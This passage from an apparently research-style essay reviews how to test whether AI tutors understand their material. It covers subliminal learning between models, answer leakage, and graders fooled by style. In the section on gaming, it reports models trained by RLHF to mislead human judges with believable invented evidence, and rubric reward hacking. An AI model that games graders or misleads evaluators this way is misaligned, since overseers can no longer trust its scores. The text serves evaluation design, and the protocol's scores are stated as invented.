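| Reasoning that always reached a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Correct reasoning with 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 |
| Correct reasoning with all digits randomised | 2.7 |
| Correct steps in shuffled order | 56.1 |
| Steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5 |
| Final worked solution only | 49.5 |

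(Li and colleagues print 56.7 for the original student, but the four scores they list for it average 54.2.)

Reasoning that reached a wrong answer on every problem still produced nearly three quarters of the gain. The remaining difference of 3.2 points is doubtful, because 2.5 of those points come from three AIME problems. Someone who judged the teacher only by the student's gain would have had little reason to suspect that the teacher had failed every problem.

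Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. The table only partly supports this, since randomising every digit ruined the student's performance. A teacher must also have some understanding of how arguments work to get the structure right, because a step that checks an earlier result makes sense only after that result. But a teacher can have this general understanding and still not know why a particular solution is correct.

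The student in these experiments already had plenty of ability for a teacher to draw out. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) ruled this out as an explanation by training students from random parameters. The students learned to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. In place of a teacher, the researchers used A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated distance to the goal. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of the search and a correct path. For a second group of students, they swapped the records between mazes, so each example contained a maze, the record of a search through a different maze with a different start and goal, and the correct path through the original maze.

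Students trained without search records solved 10.0% of new mazes. Those trained with the right records solved 79.9%, and those trained with swapped records solved 83.3%. Another pair of students was trained on mazes with loops and tested on an unfamiliar cave-like type. The one trained with swapped records solved 95.4%, and the one trained with the right records solved 62.1%. When students trained with swapped records wrote a correct path, the search record they wrote before it was never valid for that maze.

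The experiment shows that an explanation can greatly increase what a student learns from correct answers even when it is about a different problem. It doesn't show that students can learn from nonsense alone, because these students also received correct paths. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on consistency, because students did worse when a small share of the records was swapped than when all or none were. This may also explain why Li and colleagues' student got worse with steps from other problems. Li and colleagues mixed unrelated steps within one piece of reasoning, while each swapped maze record was still a coherent search. The effect extends beyond mazes and untrained students. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), from Valmeekam's research group, reports that Llama and Qwen models retrained on incorrect reasoning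 for question answering outperformed those retrained on correct reasoning.

All these students were retrained. A student that only reads a wrong or irrelevant lesson may not benefit from it, and may copy from it instead. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model that read a worked example about splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two groups, each adding up to around 18, to make two four-digit numbers as close as possible. The model was then given a different problem, about which arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 are divisible by 22, and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18.

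The paper treats this as a mistake, and the model did carry over a step without checking that it applied. But the conclusion is true if the arrangement uses each digit once. For the number to be divisible by 11, the two sums must differ by a multiple of 11. They add up to 36, so their difference is even, and it can't exceed 26 − 10 = 16. The difference must therefore be 0, which makes both sums 18. A student can thus get a correct step from a lesson that gives no reason for it, and a test that scored only such steps would credit the teacher.

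To control for the form of the lessons, researchers can give a matched student lessons of the same length and style about other problems, as in the maze experiment. Only the original student's gain beyond the matched student's is evidence that the content of the lessons helped. A second comparison, with lessons that contain plausible errors, would show whether it mattered that the teacher was right.

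### Skills that pass through unrelated text

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from text that doesn't mention them. They called this subliminal learning. In one experiment they told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and retrained a student on the filtered output. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often. This happened when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, the teacher came from GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

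The same researchers found that abilities, not just preferences such as a love of owls, can pass from teacher to student in this way. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes their experiment with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs that stood for nothing. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started with the same initial parameters as the teacher and learned only to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Although its training included no digits or labels, the student could then classify digits far better than chance.

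The shared starting point explains how this is possible. Suppose training moved the teacher's parameters from the starting point by a small amount Δ. On any input, its outputs then change by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each parameter affects each output. A student at the same starting point that takes a small step to match those outputs moves by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

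Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²,

which is never negative. Whatever the input is, imitating the teacher can't move the student away from it and usually moves the student a little closer. If the student starts elsewhere, its J is different and nothing guarantees an overlap.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that a language model can gain a skill from a teacher's answers to unrelated requests. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, which raised its accuracy to over 95%. The trained copy then answered 11,000 general requests, and the researchers removed anything that mentioned counting letters or spelling. After a student was retrained on the remaining answers, its letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. When they adjusted only certain layers of both models, the student reached 59.8%.

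The researchers included the controls that a student-gain test would need. A student retrained on the original model's answers to the same requests stayed at 26.6%; that model had not practised counting. A student from another family, Nvidia's Nemotron, scored 9.5% after retraining on the skilled teacher's answers and 9.3% on the unskilled teacher's. Direct training raised Nemotron to 80.9%, so it could learn to count letters, but it learned nothing about counting from the Qwen teacher's answers.

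To test whether the unrelated answers only drew out an ability that Qwen already had, Dubiński and colleagues used a task that no model could have seen before, predicting the four outputs of a small neural network with random parameters. After training, the student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for its teacher and 27% for the best simple linear formula. This is teaching in the narrow sense, even though the lessons were unrelated to the task. But it worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens at each position. A student retrained on the text alone learned the format of the answers but nothing about the function that the network computes.

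Some transfer can occur when teacher and student do not share a base model, though usually very little. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, retrained many small Pythia models on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. When teacher and student were the same model, the student's preference rose above that of every control in 97% of runs, and in those runs the typical rise was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had started from different parameters and seen their training text in a different order, this happened in 19% of runs, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. A reader also cannot easily spot what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes evidence that most of the effect depends on the rare positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens.

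A tester who retrains students should therefore use students built on a different base model from the teacher's, and compare them with students retrained on text from an unskilled copy of the teacher. Having a third model reword the lessons would also help, because it keeps their meaning while changing many of the exact tokens. The mechanism changes the student's parameters, so it can't explain gains in a student that reads the lessons without being retrained, such as the copy of itself that Llama 3.1 70B taught in EducationQ.

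## How teaching tests can be gamed and how to design against it

Gaming a teaching test means raising a model's score, by training or selection, without improving what the model understands. This can happen unintentionally. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model that all understand fractions equally well, and chance typically moves each version's tutoring score up or down by 2 points. The best of the 20 will score about 3.7 points above their true level, and the developer will probably release that one. Retesting that version on new questions removes the advantage it got from chance.

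The effects of training are harder to remove. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, the grader's biases and random noise. Testing on new questions averages out the noise, but a model that learned to exploit the biases during training will still score high on any questions the same grader marks.

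### Answers that reach the student

A student model that answers "$18" after a lesson about Janet's ducks may have worked out the answer or read it in the lesson. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early way to distinguish the two. The paper uses it to test whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer, but it can also test whether a lesson helps a student find the correct answer.

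The student answers each question three times, once from the question alone, once from the explanation alone and once from both. If the explanation alone is enough, it leaks the answer. The tester then works out how much adding the explanation to the question helps, separately for the two groups of questions, and takes the average:

adjusted gain = ½ × (gain where the explanation leaks + gain where it does not).

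Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer. On those 80 questions, the student goes from 40 correct answers to 72, a gain of 40 percentage points. On the other 20, it goes from 10 to 11, a gain of 5 points. The ordinary gain is 33 points and the adjusted gain is 22.5. The 5-point gain is the best guide to what the student learned from the explanations.

The adjustment can change which explanations look best. On a set of commonsense questions, the observer was right 92.3% of the time with one model's explanations and 90.1% with people's. After the adjustment, the people's explanations scored 14.7 and the model's −1.3. Crowd workers' ratings would have been a poor substitute, because the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

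The observer was a small language model, and it missed many leaks. When three of the researchers did the same task by hand, they could tell the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that the model had classed as not leaking. Leaking isn't necessarily a fault, since the observer classed about 85% of people's explanations on the commonsense questions as leaking.

It is therefore better to test the student on a question that the lesson didn't answer. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, did this while training tutors by reinforcement learning. They paired 8,671 mathematics problems with variants that had new numbers or a new story. The tutor discussed one problem and the student then attempted the variant. During this test the student could see its own messages from the lesson, but the researchers had replaced each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)". When the student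 improved, they measured its gain as a share of the improvement that was possible:

(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before).

A student that goes from 60% to 70% has a gain of 0.25, because it had 40 points left to gain.

Stating the answer no longer raised a tutor's score, but it didn't lower it either. Macina and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any conversation in which another model judged that the tutor had given away the solution or said something false. A tutor with 4 billion parameters gave away the solution in 31% of conversations when trained with the penalty and 61% when trained without it. The student's gain was almost the same (0.25 with the penalty and 0.23 without). Two other tutors gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations and still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14. These results show that a transfer test needs a separate check for whether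 the tutor gives away the solution, although the exact rates are uncertain because the researchers trained only one tutor per condition.

That check has to look for more than the final answer. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) also counts it as a leak when a tutor gives away the decisive calculation, or narrows the search so much that the learner no longer has to construct the key step. By this standard, "multiply 9 by 2" leaks the solution to the duck problem about as badly as "$18" does. To deal with tutors that reveal a solution piece by piece over several sessions, Muttineni, David and Narayan keep a ledger of how much of it the student has already received (*Leaks by Installments*, 2026).

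A tutor's score also depends on the rule for marking the new problem. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) reports that students' success rate on a new problem after tutoring was 42.1% when the answer had to match the reference exactly and 81.3% when a model judged the same conversations. A developer who chose the rule after seeing the results could nearly double a tutor's score, so testers should fix the rule in advance.

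### Lessons that the model has stored

A tutor that never leaks an answer may still be lesson-matching, because much suitable material is public. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a published collection of 2,000 real online chats between tutors and middle-school pupils. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) lists published collections of common errors, including MalruleLib, which turns documented misconceptions into small programs that make the same mistake on any suitable problem. Together, these collections contain problems, pupils' wrong answers and tutors' replies, which are most of what a tutoring test needs. Developers rarely publish their training text, so it is hard to tell how many of a model's replies come from such sources.

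Some good tutoring moves, such as asking "Why did you do that?", fit almost any problem. On TutorMoments, a test built from real tutoring sessions, Claude Opus 4.8's score for pushing pupils to reason rose from 0.48 to 0.92 when its instructions included the marking criteria. The largest tutor that Macina and colleagues trained asked pupils to justify a step in 9.0% of its moves before training and 21.8% after, although such requests were not part of the reward. The same training eliminated requests for the pupil to work independently. Those requests tend to help over several problems, but each training conversation covered only one.

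To detect lesson-matching, testers have to change the problem so that the stored lesson no longer works. In the problem about Janet's ducks, for example, Janet could sell her eggs only in pairs, at $2 a pair. With nine eggs left, she can sell four pairs and make $8, but a tutor that recites the usual lesson will still multiply 9 by 2. Rewording the problem isn't enough, since the advantage from stored answers survived rewording in Singh's LeakScale experiment. New numbers aren't enough either, because the usual lesson works for any number of eggs.

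A newly invented concept is a stronger safeguard, because no lesson on it exists. The tester might make up a game and have the model teach a pupil to score it. The model may still have stored lessons on similar games, so this reduces lesson-matching but doesn't rule it out. A very strange game could also be too hard for someone who understands the underlying mathematics, so testers should check that people can learn it.

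Unfamiliar errors test whether the model can diagnose a pupil rather than recall a known misconception. Testers can make them by altering or combining the rules in a collection such as MalruleLib. Real pupils can make errors that look just as artificial, such as Benny's belief that 2/10 is 1.2. The error has to be consistent, or there is no rule for the model to find. A model that finds the rule by checking possible rules against the pupil's answers isn't gaming the test, because that is part of diagnosis.

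### Explanations that please the grader

If people or models grade the explanations, training can make a model more convincing without making it right more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with a small Llama model that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. People had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The researchers then trained the model on two versions of a reward that imitated human approval.

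After training, people approved of the model's answers 6.0 points more often in one version and 9.4 points more often in the other, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in the first version and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the second. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending another, which made the mistake easy to spot. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the model misled people far less often.

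Detailed checklists don't prevent gaming. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and scientific questions, with another model grading its replies against a checklist. They then had three stronger models review the criteria for which the trained model had newly begun to get credit. With a weak grader, the share of these new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during the medical training. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was giving full credit for half of a two-part criterion. In a tutoring test, for example, a criterion might require a reply to name and explain the pupil's mistake, and a grader might give full credit to a reply that only names it.

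A strong grader also can't make up for what the checklist omits. After the medical training with the strong grader, judges using the checklist preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of prompts, but the same kind of judges without it preferred the original model's replies on 78.4%. The judges without the checklist rated the trained model's replies as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the checklists' weight was for including something, and only about 9% was for avoiding faults.

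*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes randomly omitting some rubric criteria at each training step, and reports that omitting 30% to 50% works best. Someone testing a finished model could similarly keep some criteria secret and add others that penalise false or irrelevant statements.

Graders also respond to appearance. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of replies with the same content, one in plain prose and the other formatted with markdown. The share of pairs in which the judge preferred markdown, minus the share in which it preferred plain prose, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.10 for GPT-4o, with the other three in between. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred markdown 57% of the time. Length had a less consistent effect. Llama 3.3 favoured longer replies (0.44 on a similar scale), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter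 ones (−0.12).

Telling a grader to ignore style may not work. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models were told to grade only the content, but grammatical errors, informal language and non-native phrasing still affected the marks they gave essays. Testers can reduce the problem by converting all replies to the same plain format before grading. It also helps to show each pair of replies in both orders and have the grader score separate criteria before it decides. In Soumik's study, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 points, though only to 69.5%.

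An explanation can bias a grader who is supposed to judge the answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of correct ones when they saw the answers alone, but only 29.7% and 12.6% when a short justification accompanied the same answers. The justification made them more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, and on average they were no better or clearly worse at telling the two apart. They had been 1.33 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, and with the justification they were only 1.24 times as likely. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that model-written arguments also shifted people's views of which answers to commonsense questions were plausible.

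Graders can avoid this effect by marking the answer before they see the explanation. Marking the explanation itself is safer when it relies on claims that could turn out to be false. For instance, the tester can have the tutor predict a pupil's answers to the next five problems, since a confident tone doesn't make those predictions correct.

### Students that do not make pupils' mistakes

Language models that play the pupil create another opening for gaming, because many of them correct their mistakes whatever the tutor says. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, had seven models play pupils who had given a wrong answer because of some misconception. One of three kinds of feedback followed. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception, misaligned feedback addressed a different one, and generic feedback only said that the answer was wrong.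 Their score is

T − ½(M + G),

where T, M and G are the shares of answers that the pupil corrected after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A pupil who really held the misconception would score well above 0.

On arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B corrected 96%, 94% and 93% of its answers, for a score of about 0.02. With a student like this, a tutor who says "try again" does almost as well as one who finds the misconception. The researchers hadn't told the models the misconception, so it isn't surprising that they didn't hold on to it. But models abandoned the misconception after any kind of feedback, even when they had first written out reasoning that fitted it. Models that were better at solving problems were less realistic as pupils. Training on examples of pupils who resist irrelevant feedback raised one small model's score by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and 0.25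 on a set of real multiple-choice questions.

Scarlatos and colleagues compared simulated pupils with real ones by having models write the pupil's next message in the published chats. When the real pupil had made a mistake, models that were only told to act like a pupil made the same mistake 1% to 3% of the time. Models fine-tuned on other chats did so 5% to 8% of the time. Even a model given a summary of how the pupil behaved in the whole conversation did so only 19% of the time. Some mismatch is unavoidable, since a real pupil might make a different mistake on another day.

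Macina and colleagues avoided role-play by using a weak model that made real mistakes, though not necessarily the kind that children make. Adak and colleagues recommend comparing simulated learners with real ones on the errors they make, how long their misconceptions last and how they recover. This comparison matters most for claims about how much pupils will learn. For testing whether a tutor understands a solution, I think a definite, persistent error is more important than a typical one, and a simple program that follows a wrong rule is enough to produce it.

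### A worked protocol

The following protocol is an illustration with invented scores. The testers make up 40 small games and give the pupil a different wrong rule for each. In one game, each tile adds 10 points and each pair of tiles that share a side subtracts 2. A row of four tiles contains three such pairs, so it scores 40 − 6 = 34, but the pupil, using its wrong rule, says 36.

At least two wrong rules would produce this answer. The pupil may think that a tile can belong to only one pair, so that a row of four has two pairs. Or the pupil may think that only tiles with a neighbour on both sides lose points, and there are two of those. A row of five would distinguish them, because the one-pair rule gives 46 and the middle-tile rule gives 44. (The correct score is 42.) The testers have planted the one-pair rule. The protocol then has five parts:

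1. **Diagnosis.** A program plays the pupil and follows the one-pair rule exactly. The teacher model can have it score three more layouts, and must then predict its answers for another five on which the rule gives a wrong score.
2. **Teaching.** The teacher model teaches a student model that the testers have trained to keep the wrong rule until someone addresses it. The lesson covers only rows of tiles.
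3. **Transfer.** With the teacher's messages hidden, the student scores five layouts of other shapes, which the teacher has never seen. A rectangle of two rows of three tiles has seven pairs, so it scores 60 − 14 = 46. A student that has only learned the formula for a row of n tiles, 10n − 2(n − 1), will answer 50.
4. **Comparisons.** Identical students get no teacher, a textbook passage that works through a row of four, or a lesson from a copy of their own model without the wrong rule.
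5. **Models that must fail.** The testers take a small model that can't score the new shapes. They fine-tune one copy only on answers to the row problems, and another only on good lessons about rows.

The testers also have to confirm that both fine-tuned copies still can't score the new shapes. A copy that can might have learned the idea behind the game from its training, in which case it should pass the test.

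| Teacher | Row problems solved | Lesson grade out of 10 | Pupil's answers predicted | Student's transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 20% |
| Textbook passage | – | – | – | 35% |
| Student's own model | 80% | 6.5 | 24% | 37% |
| Trained on answers only | 98% | 3.0 | 11% | 21% |
| Trained on lessons only | 90% | 8.6 | 16% | 36% |
| Model A | 96% | 8.1 | 81% | 58% |
| Model B | 97% | 9.0 | 22% | 38% |
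| Model C | 95% | 8.3 | 27% | 57% |

The two fine-tuned models, one trained on answers and the other on lessons, both predict the pupil's answers poorly, and their students score at most one point higher than students who had only the textbook passage. Yet the model trained on answers would come first on an ordinary benchmark, and a grader would prefer the other fine-tuned model's lessons to Model A's. If the model trained on lessons had reached a transfer score of 55%, the testers would have to stop treating transfer scores as evidence of understanding, however plausible Model A's result looked.

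Model A's students score 38 points more than students with no teacher and 23 points more than students given the passage. The second comparison is more useful because the passage involves no understanding of the games. If the advantage over the passage varies between games with a standard deviation of 30 points, its standard error over 40 games is 30/√40, or about 4.7 points. Model A's advantage is therefore far too large to attribute to chance, but Model B's 3-point advantage could easily be chance. Although Model B has the highest lesson grade, these results give no reason to think that it understands the games.

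Model C teaches as effectively as Model A but can't predict the pupil's answers. Its lessons may have made clear that every touching pair counts once, so that the pupil could work out the rest. These results are evidence that Model C understands the games but is poor at diagnosis. The testers could describe the one-pair rule to Model C and ask when the rule gives the right score. It does so whenever no tile touches more than one other, and Model C could work this out by understanding the game, without guessing about the pupil.

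Repeating the fine-tuning would let the testers estimate a likelihood ratio instead of guessing it. Suppose they train 20 models on lessons only, and none passes by predicting more than 60% of the pupil's answers, while 14 out of 20 mathematics teachers do. The true pass rate for such models could still be as high as 14%. Dividing the teachers' 70% pass rate by 14% gives a ratio of 5, so the results support only a moderate ratio even though every model failed. The calculation also assumes that models that understand would do as well as the teachers.

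### What the protocol costs and misses

The protocol is expensive because the testers have to write 40 games, check that people can learn them, recruit teachers and train dozens of small models. They can use each game for only one round of testing, because developers may train models on it once it becomes public. If the testers keep the games secret, outsiders can't check the results. A reasonable compromise is to publish each set after use and write a new one for the next round.

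The fine-tuned models also represent only the kinds of matching the testers thought of. They were trained on far fewer lessons than a leading model, whose training data may include a lesson on a very similar game. They could also fail because small models are bad at long conversations. The lesson grade of 8.6 counts somewhat against this, but graders can misjudge lessons.

A developer who knew the protocol could train a model on thousands of invented games with planted errors. The model's scores would rise, and the testers would have to find out whether it had learned to diagnose mistakes in general or only in games of this kind. They could test it on unfamiliar errors in fractions or physics, without announcing the subject beforehand.

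The simulated pupils are also a weakness, because a program that follows one rule never gets bored or switches methods halfway through a problem. A tutor that easily identifies the one-pair rule might make little progress with a pupil like Benny, who changed his answers to fit the answer key.
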